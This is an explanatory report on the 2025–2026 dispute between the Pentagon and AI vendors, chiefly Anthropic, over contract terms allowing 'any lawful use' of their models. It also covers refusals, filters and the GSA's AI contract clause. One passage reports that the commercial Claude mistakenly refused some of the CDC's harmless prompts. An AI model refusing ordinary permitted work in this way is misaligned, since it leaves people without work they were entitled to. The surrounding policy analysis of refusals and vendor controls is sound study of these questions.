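# The Pentagon's demand that AI vendors permit all lawful military uses

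## How the US military buys commercial AI and who sets the limits on its use

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) buys large language models from the same companies that sell them to the public. These models, the programs behind chatbots, answer questions, write and analyse text and code, and carry out whole tasks with little supervision when a user gives them access to other software. Four American companies are relevant here: Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

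AI vendors usually set rules for how customers may use their models. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its rules and let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made this requirement a standard term for the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on two uses. One was mass domestic surveillance, meaning the collection or analysis of data on large numbers of people in the United States without individual suspicion. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision.

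The dispute went to court and then to Congress. It raises the questions of whether a supplier may limit choices that belong to elected and military authorities, and whether a developer may refuse uses it judges dangerous or unreliable. The answers depend a good deal on the mechanics of government procurement, which few outsiders see.

### Usage policies, refusals and filters

A usage policy is a vendor's set of rules on what customers may do with its model. Anthropic's public policy bars customers from exploiting cyber vulnerabilities, designing weapons or watching people without their consent, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Much of that is routine work for an army or a spy agency, so Anthropic wrote looser terms for government. By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations,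 analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these government terms among the undisputed facts.

A rule of this kind works as a contract term, which does not by itself prevent the forbidden use. If the customer breaks its promise and the vendor finds out, the vendor can object, end the deal or sue.

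Developers can limit how a model is used by training it to decline certain requests, which it then does on the spot, whether or not anyone at the company is watching. The consumer version of ChatGPT will not help rank targets for drone strikes, The Intercept reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Such refusals are imprecise, since a model usually has only the conversation to go on and cannot check who is typing. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Claude Gov, the version that Anthropic built for national security customers, refuses less. The Pentagon has shown interest in reducing refusals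 further. A contract document that it and OpenAI both call a draft describes OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates".

The vendor can also put controls around the model, such as filters that block some requests and answers, logs that its staff review, and accounts that it can suspend. These controls require the vendor to have access to the system after delivery, which is easy when the model runs in the vendor's own cloud but may be impossible when it runs on a classified government network.

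Very little of this outer layer remained on Claude Gov. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" for Pentagon work. In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed Claude and that the Pentagon can test models beforehand, Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

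One of the Pentagon's worries was that a vendor could veto an operation in progress, but a company that can neither see nor stop what the military does with its model is poorly placed to do so. It also cannot tell whether the military is keeping its promise. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that enforcement depends in practice more on the technical controls a vendor can maintain after deployment than on the wording of the contract. By that standard, Anthropic's two exceptions were weak even before anyone challenged them, apart from any refusals that remained in the model's training.

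### Standard contracts, other transaction agreements and integrators

How the military buys an AI model determines whose terms it must follow. By default, it buys through a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rules, and a defense supplement called DFARS.

The rules for buying commercial software ordinarily favour the seller. Under the FAR's *12.212 Computer software* (2026), agencies acquire it under the licence customarily offered to the public, and receive only the rights in that licence, provided it is consistent with federal law and otherwise meets the government's needs. The Pentagon's own version, the DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy*, is substantively the same, with an exception for licences that conflict with procurement law or "do not otherwise satisfy user needs". The Pentagon rewrote its commercial-buying rules from 1 February 2026,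 but kept a reference to this software policy in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*.

Both sides can cite the rule to support their position. A vendor can argue that software is normally sold with conditions, and that officials may not require it to grant further rights of use except by mutual agreement. The Pentagon can reply that it decides what it needs, and that a licence excluding a lawful military use does not meet those needs. Under this rule, neither side can impose a licence on the other. If they cannot agree, the Pentagon can buy elsewhere and the vendor can decline to sell.

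Once a vendor has signed, the government has more power over the contract. It can end a standard contract for its own convenience and direct changes to the work. A contractor that objects brings its claim under the Contract Disputes Act, and in the meantime it must usually "proceed diligently with performance of the contract", as Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) explains. Tillipman notes that a contractor that wins usually receives money. If a vendor is worried about a particular use of its model, that remedy comes months or years after the use.

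The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was an other transaction agreement, a legally binding deal outside the FAR. NASA was the first to use these agreements, after the space legislation of 1958, and Congress later let the Pentagon use them too, partly to attract companies that had no interest in ordinary government contracts. The Pentagon uses them for research, prototypes and production. A company that won its prototype agreement in competition and completed it successfully can move into production without competing again. Some laws still apply, including the Procurement Integrity Act and the rules on how agencies spend appropriated money. But the FAR does not apply automatically, as the Defense Acquisition University's *Other Transactions* explains, so a vendor cannot simply rely on the FAR's rule about customary licences.

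The military is therefore bound by whatever terms the two sides wrote down. To change them later without the vendor's consent, the Pentagon may need to have reserved that right in the agreement, and the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) advises officials to consider doing so. The guide also tells them to settle in advance who may terminate the agreement, when, and what each side then owes. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements, and the guide says there is "no statutory process" for resolving disagreements about their terms. The parties can write their own procedure or adopt the standard one, but they are not required to do either.

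The military can also get a model indirectly, through an integrator, a company that builds a larger system partly from other firms' software and sells the whole. The relevant integrator here is Palantir, which makes data-analysis platforms for the military. The government has a contract with Palantir, which has a separate contract with the developer. Anthropic's usage policy bound the platform partners, who had agreed to it, and reached the military through them. A developer that thinks the military has overstepped therefore has to start with the integrator, its own customer, and its rights depend on a commercial agreement that the government may never have negotiated.

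The arrangement looks just as awkward for the military. Reed Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that planners feared relying on Palantir and then discovering in the middle of an operation that a supplier's condition barred them from using its product. Anthropic has no remote switch, which partly addresses that fear, but a contractor such as Palantir might still stop on its own rather than breach a licence.

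### From Project Maven to the July 2025 agreements

AI developers have turned down military work before. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring artificial intelligence into the armed forces, and Google's part in it led some employees to protest and resign. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Unlike Anthropic, it did not ask to continue the work under conditions it set.

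The industry then loosened its restrictions on military use. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms in 2024, and that in 2025 Google reversed its own ban on using its AI for surveillance and for weapons. Companies can loosen their usage policies as freely as they wrote them, which limits how far those policies can be relied on to restrain the military.

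On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced two-year prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself. Courtney Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

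In September 2026, The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They had also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, report on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. The Pentagon could brief them on its missions, threats and plans for adopting AI, and give them test data drawn from military uses. Google was to brief officials on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on responsible use. Later amendments added deliverables that the government has blacked out. An amendment with OpenAI, dated 27 February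 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside military commands.

All four companies also had to provide the Pentagon with "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of what might go wrong with their own future models. The stated reason was that the developers understood those risks better than the Pentagon did. When Anthropic later argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, it was giving roughly the kind of opinion the Pentagon had hired it to give, though the Pentagon did not have to follow it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessors should do the work instead.

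Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, draws a different conclusion from the papers. The agreements include refining models for "autonomous systems", among other things, and she thinks such close work with the military casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended in public. That wording alone is weak support for her inference, because "autonomous systems" covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets, and a company can work on other autonomous systems while refusing to work on those weapons. Her claim that the developers were working closely with the military by then is better supported.

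### Claude on classified networks and the GenAI.mil platform

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025. Albergotti reported that Claude reached classified users through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the two exceptions were in force. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the company as the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks and listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among the uses.

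Claude runs inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, and by March 2026 it was generating proposed targets for the American campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites. Claude's share of the work in such systems is unclear, but people at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of a customized application. The Pentagon has since been replacing Claude. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, put the transition at about two-thirds complete in June 2026, with OpenAI's models and Gemini going onto classified networks instead.

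GenAI.mil serves a much wider group of users doing more ordinary work. Hegseth announced it in December 2025 as a platform on which Pentagon personnel could do research, format documents and analyse images, and it offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for unclassified work. Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating an agreement to add Claude in the fall of 2025, and during those talks the Pentagon first asked the company to drop its usage policy and accept "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic, the Pentagon soon extended this demand to every present and future deployment of Claude, including those already running on Anthropic's conditions.

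## The January 2026 memorandum and the contract clauses that followed

The lawful-use requirement became general policy on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth sent a six-page memorandum on AI strategy to the Pentagon's senior leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors. Most of the memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), is about speed. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to lead the effort. One, GenAI.mil, was to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models at every level of classification. Another, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it.

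The requirement takes up a few lines on the fifth page, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This second instruction has no deadline or responsible official, but it may reach further than the first because it concerns the models themselves.

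### Contract language and model behaviour

A vendor that signs an "any lawful use" clause can no longer object to a lawful use as a breach of contract, but the clause doesn't change how its model behaves. Hegseth's order covers any contract "through which AI services are procured", which is broad enough to include contracts with integrators such as Palantir. An integrator that accepted the clause would need matching rights from each developer whose model it builds into its products.

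Hegseth did not say whether the language had to go into existing contracts or only into new ones. He also did not mention other transaction agreements, such as the 2025 deal with Anthropic, which do not automatically include standard clauses.

The sentence about models can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, "usage policy constraints" are just the vendor's written rules, so a contract that permits every lawful use gives the Pentagon what it asked for. The order on contract language follows directly from this reading, and Hegseth introduced it with the word "Therefore", as if the clause were the means of getting unconstrained models.

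The broader reading includes refusals, which constrain the military more immediately than a written rule does. If a contract permits any lawful use but the model declines an officer's request to rank targets for a strike, the permission has little practical effect until someone retrains the model, removes a filter or brings in another product. The draft contract document that describes OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" suggests that the Pentagon cares about refusals as well as the legal wording.

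On the broader reading the standard is also very demanding, because Hegseth objected to any constraint that "may" limit a lawful application. The same request can be lawful from one user and unlawful from another, and the model often cannot distinguish the two. A model trained never to refuse a lawful military request will therefore carry out some unlawful ones. The Pentagon can answer that commanders and military lawyers are responsible for judging legality, and that a model, like a rifle, is not. This answer is good where a person checks the model's output before anyone acts on it, but it is less convincing for the agents that Hegseth wanted in battle management, which may take many steps before anyone checks them.

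Models sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake rather than because of a usage policy, as the ordinary commercial Claude apparently did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Vendors have their own reasons to fix these errors. An official who wants an unconstrained model would still have to work out which refusals are errors and which reflect a policy, and the memorandum includes no test for this.

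### Speed, new models and waivable rules

Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI developers use "alignment" to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word, but if he meant it in this sense, he was willing to get models sooner even if they sometimes did not do what their users wanted.

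Hegseth offered no evidence for the comparison, and it seems hard to settle because it depends on how quickly rivals would field similar systems and how much harm a misaligned model would do in each job. He did not distinguish between a drafting tool, which might waste someone's afternoon by misreading an instruction, and an agent in the kill chain. This puts developers in an awkward position if they call a model too unreliable for some military use, as Anthropic soon did, because Hegseth had already decided to accept that kind of risk.

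Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange this with vendors and made it a primary criterion for future purchases. A month leaves little time to test a model or to build a separate government version that refuses less, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. A vendor that misses the deadline might have to deliver the public model with all its refusals, which the sentence about usage policy constraints was meant to prevent. Vendors can meet both demands only if they prepare the military version before the public release.

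The memorandum also strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position. Hegseth told program managers to build systems from replaceable parts, with enough documentation for outsiders to connect a new part without the main contractor's help. If the military can easily swap one model for another, it has less reason to accept any single vendor's conditions.

The section headed "Wartime Approach to Blockers" has the most far-reaching consequences for limits on use, though it does not mention vendors. In it, Hegseth listed things that slow down new technology, including security approvals, testing, certification, contracting and hiring. He ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and have authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". These are rules that the Pentagon or another part of the executive branch made without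 a statute requiring them. The board cannot waive an act of Congress, and an internal memorandum cannot exempt the military from the Constitution.

Much of what restrains military AI is policy of this kind. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, is an internal document that the Pentagon can rewrite. Hegseth did not mention that directive, and most of his examples are ordinary administrative hurdles, but his list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which could include a weapons rule that requires extra review. He did not require the board to publish its waivers or give reasons for them. He separately told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, so older guidance could change even without a waiver.

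A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" because Pentagon policy already forbids the uses that worry it is relying on a protection the Pentagon can withdraw without asking. A limit in the contract is a promise to the vendor, and the board cannot waive the vendor's rights. So the Pentagon needed the board to remove internal rules and the new contract language to remove the vendors' rules. A law firm's post on LexBlog, a legal blogging site, similarly interprets the memorandum as leaving no limits on use except those in statutes.

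There is a reasonable case for the board. Internal rules accumulate over the years, often because one office wanted them, and an elected government is entitled to drop those it thinks are not worth the delay. If a limit is important enough to bind the military against the judgment of its civilian leaders, Congress can enact it. But until Congress acts, the limit may last only as long as officials want to keep it.

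### The Pentagon's unpublished clause

No standard lawful-use clause from the Pentagon is public as of December 2026, and no public report shows whether the Pentagon met its 8 July deadline. The LexBlog post had earlier described the language as "not yet publicly released". The rewritten commercial-buying rules that took effect three weeks after the memorandum still pointed officials to vendors' customary licences.

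The Pentagon may have finished the clause and put it only into unpublished contracts. Or it may have given up on uniform wording and negotiated with each vendor separately. OpenAI got limits written into its lawful-use agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed text that every vendor must sign.

The same paragraph of the memorandum also dealt with ideology, and the Pentagon has since produced template language on that subject. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, the principal director for defense pricing, contracting and acquisition policy, sent acquisition leaders a memo with three attachments. The attachments help officials choose which documents to request from a vendor, tell bidders what to submit, and supply wording for the final contract. They implement a 2025 executive order by President Trump that requires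 federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Tenaglia called compliance mandatory but let each part of the Pentagon adapt the wording to the purchase and its level of risk. Harper does not mention lawful use in describing the templates.

The phrase "any lawful use" does not settle who decides whether a disputed use is lawful, or whether the vendor must wait for a court ruling before it can object. It also does not settle whether the permission expands when the law changes after signing, or whether the vendor must do anything about a model that refuses. Without the missing text, vendors and the public can only guess. A short clause could answer all of these questions in the Pentagon's favour, or it could let a vendor keep its refusals.

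### The civilian draft of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from. The best known are those in the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts for commercial products and services. On 6 March 2026 the GSA published a draft clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for contracts that supply AI.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. A vendor can often cut off a customer that breaks the terms of an ordinary licence, but the irrevocable licence would have required it to keep supplying the system until the contract ended, even if it found a lawful use abhorrent. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors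 Providing or Using AI* pointed out that the draft did not define "lawful Government purpose".

A separate sentence barred the AI system from turning down a request for output or analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves.

The draft was therefore more precise than Hegseth's memorandum. It treated permission and refusal separately and limited what the vendor had to change. A vendor would presumably have had to remove filters and other added controls that enforced its own policies, but could have kept refusals already trained into the model. The wording is still awkward, because it says the system "must not refuse", which would also cover trained refusals. For a model like Claude Gov, whose monitor could not block anything, the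 ban on refusals would have made little difference. The licence would have mattered much more, since Anthropic's two exceptions depended mainly on the contract.

The clause would also have overridden any conflicting terms from the contractor or the developer. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* called this a reversal of the agency's decade-long effort to accommodate commercial software terms. The FAR usually starts from the vendor's customary licence, and the clause would have reversed that too.

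The draft gave vendors one way to avoid some of its terms. When an agency placed an order, it and the contractor could agree to change several paragraphs of the clause, including the one with the licence and the ban on refusals. A vendor with a strong product might have persuaded an agency to exclude certain uses, but the vendor would have had to ask for an exception to the government's terms rather than start from its own.

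A less noticed provision would have made usage policies harder to enforce. The draft required "eyes off" handling of government data, so a vendor's staff could view prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. They also had to record each viewing in a log open to the government. Agencies have good reason to want this, since officials may type sensitive information into a model, but vendors would have had little chance of noticing violations of their usage policies.

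### Industry objections and the June revision

Several law firms connected the draft with Anthropic's refusal to give up its two exceptions. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) noted that the lawful-purpose wording matched one of the conditions Anthropic had objected to. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* described the ban on refusals as "clearly written in response" to the dispute. That is plausible given the timing, but it is an inference. The draft does not mention Anthropic or the Pentagon, and Hegseth had already made lawful use a standard demand in January.

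Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that the ban on refusals could override safety guardrails that developers build in during training and that are difficult to separate from the rest of the model. The firm also complained that nobody could tell what counted as a "discretionary policy". A developer that trains a model to refuse help with bomb-making is partly following its own policy and partly trying to prevent crimes, and the draft gave a contractor no way of knowing which description an agency would choose. GSA's assurance about retraining answers some of these objections, but it does not protect filters, which can serve the same mixture of purposes.

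The draft also made contractors that resell other companies' models responsible for the developer's compliance with the whole clause, even if the developer had no contract with the government. A reseller would have had to guarantee that someone else's model would not refuse requests on policy grounds. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) also lists complaints about the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components, including open-source ones, and the agency's use of an informal process for such a large change.

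GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and put off adding the clause to its schedule contracts. On 17 June it published a new draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invited comments until 3 August. In the notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said it wanted feedback before deciding whether to use formal rulemaking, a quicker "deviation" from its existing rules, or both.

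The new draft dropped both provisions that resembled Hegseth's memorandum. According to Pullin and colleagues, the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed this limit among the draft's key protections for contractors. The draft also removed the sentence that barred policy-based refusals.

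GSA's updated clause still overrode conflicting commercial terms, however, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Any dispute would therefore be about how the order describes the work. If an order calls for a use that the vendor's public policy forbids, the government can argue that the licence covers that use and that the clause overrides the policy. The vendor can protect itself by reading the order carefully and declining to sign such an order. That is still far better for the vendor than the March licence, under which a contract for summarizing documents could have allowed any other lawful use.

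Other parts of the June draft were stricter than before. It removed the right to adjust the clause order by order, so a contractor that wanted different terms needed written authorization from the contracting officer. The rules on keeping vendors' staff away from government data became more detailed. The draft also dropped the words "make commercial efforts to" from the duty to follow the administration's "unbiased AI principles", so contractors had to ensure compliance. Pullin and colleagues warned that this could cause problems for models with built-in safety policies, and advised contractors to record cases in which commercial models declined government-relevant queries. An agency could no longer object to a refusal in itself, but it might still object that the refusal showed ideological bias.

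The revised clause dropped the lawful-purpose licence, and the industry's reaction to that change was mostly relief. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a clearer scope, phased timing and changes to the obligations on developers of open-weight models, whose learned weights anyone can download. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had serious objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, but because the lawful-purpose licence was already gone, that request is weak evidence of how Palantir views the Pentagon's version.

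The episode is some evidence that vendors did not regard a lawful-use licence as a normal condition of selling to the government. When a published draft gave them the chance to object together, they did, and the provision was dropped. It is weaker evidence about whether the provision was a good idea, because software vendors have a commercial interest in controlling how customers use their products, and the law firms that criticized the draft advise those vendors. Civilian agencies also have less at stake than a military that fears losing a tool during an operation.

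### The clause in force since October 2026

In late September GSA issued a final version of the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own acquisition regulation across a category of contracts without first completing a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. It took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 13 October 2026) reported that the agency planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November.

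The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature. It generally does not cover contractors that only use such a model internally. The clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. The changes since June that Will described do not restore the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on policy-based refusals.

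Some of the new wording favours the government. In June GSA had claimed a right to suspend a model until the contractor fixed its performance problems. Now it may suspend a model at any time. It may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". A contractor has seven days to report any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. GSA had asked for similar notice in March, in the same draft that forbade policy-based refusals. The civilian agency evidently wants to know when a model becomes less restrained, even if it does not want the vendor's policies to limit which tasks the model can do.

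The revised clause reduced the duty to follow the "unbiased AI principles" to "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reported that Tillipman, who had called for several changes to the clause, responded with "Hallelujah". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the new version would do much less harm, but said it still left an official some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that agencies could label content "ideological" and use that as a reason to reject a company.

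The clause was still operating as a deviation in late November, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). GSA can leave the clause in place, rescind it or write it permanently into its regulation. The rulemaking has no announced date but will include another round of public comment.

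## The February 2026 talks with Anthropic and the argument from military authority

Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon about permitting all lawful uses when Hegseth required it of every vendor. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth told Michael to set up the Barrier Removal Board. The emails later became evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit. The rest of the account comes from court declarations, public posts and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the two sides disagree about some of the most important parts.

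### What the two sides wanted

The Pentagon wanted permission for itself, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic offered to agree, with its two exceptions. On 15 January, six days after Hegseth's memorandum, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of his proposed limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

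Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. In his public statement of 26 February, he wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. A more reliable model might therefore have ended the disagreement about weapons, but it would not have ended the one about surveillance.

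Michael rejected the proposed guardrails as "just not workable" but offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also told Amodei that the military does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. This was an obstacle because Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defense.

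The Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about missile defense from the start. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse to let Claude help stop a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defense and similar uses.

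Michael made a similar accusation in a court declaration in March. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This was probably the same conversation. Both accounts could be partly true, since the spokesman was describing written drafts and Michael something he heard in a meeting. Amodei may have given a careless answer that his company never put into a contract. If he did, it understandably alarmed an official responsible for missile defense.

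### The question about the Venezuela raid

The second disputed episode concerns the American operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The military used Claude in the operation through Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used. The official thought the question implied that Anthropic might disapprove because people had been shot in the raid. Albergotti reported that a Palantir executive was alarmed enough to tell the Pentagon.

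Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, and had not discussed it with industry partners outside routine technical conversations. Under that account, someone could still have asked a technical question that Palantir mistook for a moral one.

In the Pentagon's legal papers, Michael seems to describe the same incident without naming the operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in those papers showing whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the ethics of the operation or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use and wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the talks collapsed that Anthropic had no objection.

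Even on Michael's account, an Anthropic executive asked about a permitted use and then did nothing, which is weak evidence that the company wanted to control operations. The question does help explain the Pentagon's nervousness, because it reached officials through another supplier during active operations, and they did not know what Anthropic would do next.

### The Friday deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February (5:01 p.m. in press reports) to accept all lawful uses.

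Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban it from partnerships with the Pentagon, its affiliates and other federal agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Under that 1950 law, the president can require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense.

Amodei called these threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The Pentagon could fairly reply that depending on an essential supplier it does not trust creates a risk. But the designation is meant for suppliers who might sabotage a system, and it would be odd to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military.

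On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that it had no interest in using AI for either purpose Anthropic wanted to exclude. He added that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon had also sent Anthropic new contract language with assurances. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that the language was "framed as compromise" but came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards whenever it liked. In his emails to Michael, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He also pointed out that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out.

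Parnell's assurance described what the Pentagon wanted at the time. It did not commit a later secretary, or even Hegseth if he changed his mind. A Pentagon official gave Albergotti a reason for refusing a ban on things the Pentagon said it had no wish to do. The official said the dispute had "nothing to do with" surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." On this view, the Pentagon objected to a supplier having any such term, whatever it covered. That makes the Pentagon's position consistent, but it also means that Anthropic was right to doubt how firmly any assurance would bind.

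Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He said the Pentagon was entitled to choose another contractor, and promised to help with the move and keep Claude available on his proposed terms for as long as necessary.

The following afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation a little later. The talks continued, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought they had come "within inches" of an agreement.

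If Michael meant what he wrote, only a small gap in the wording remained, but the public argument had become much wider. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". Heck, however, described the private negotiations as cordial, and Michael did not contradict her in court.

### Voters, Congress and the choice of supplier

After the talks failed, Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Parnell had similarly said before the deadline that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

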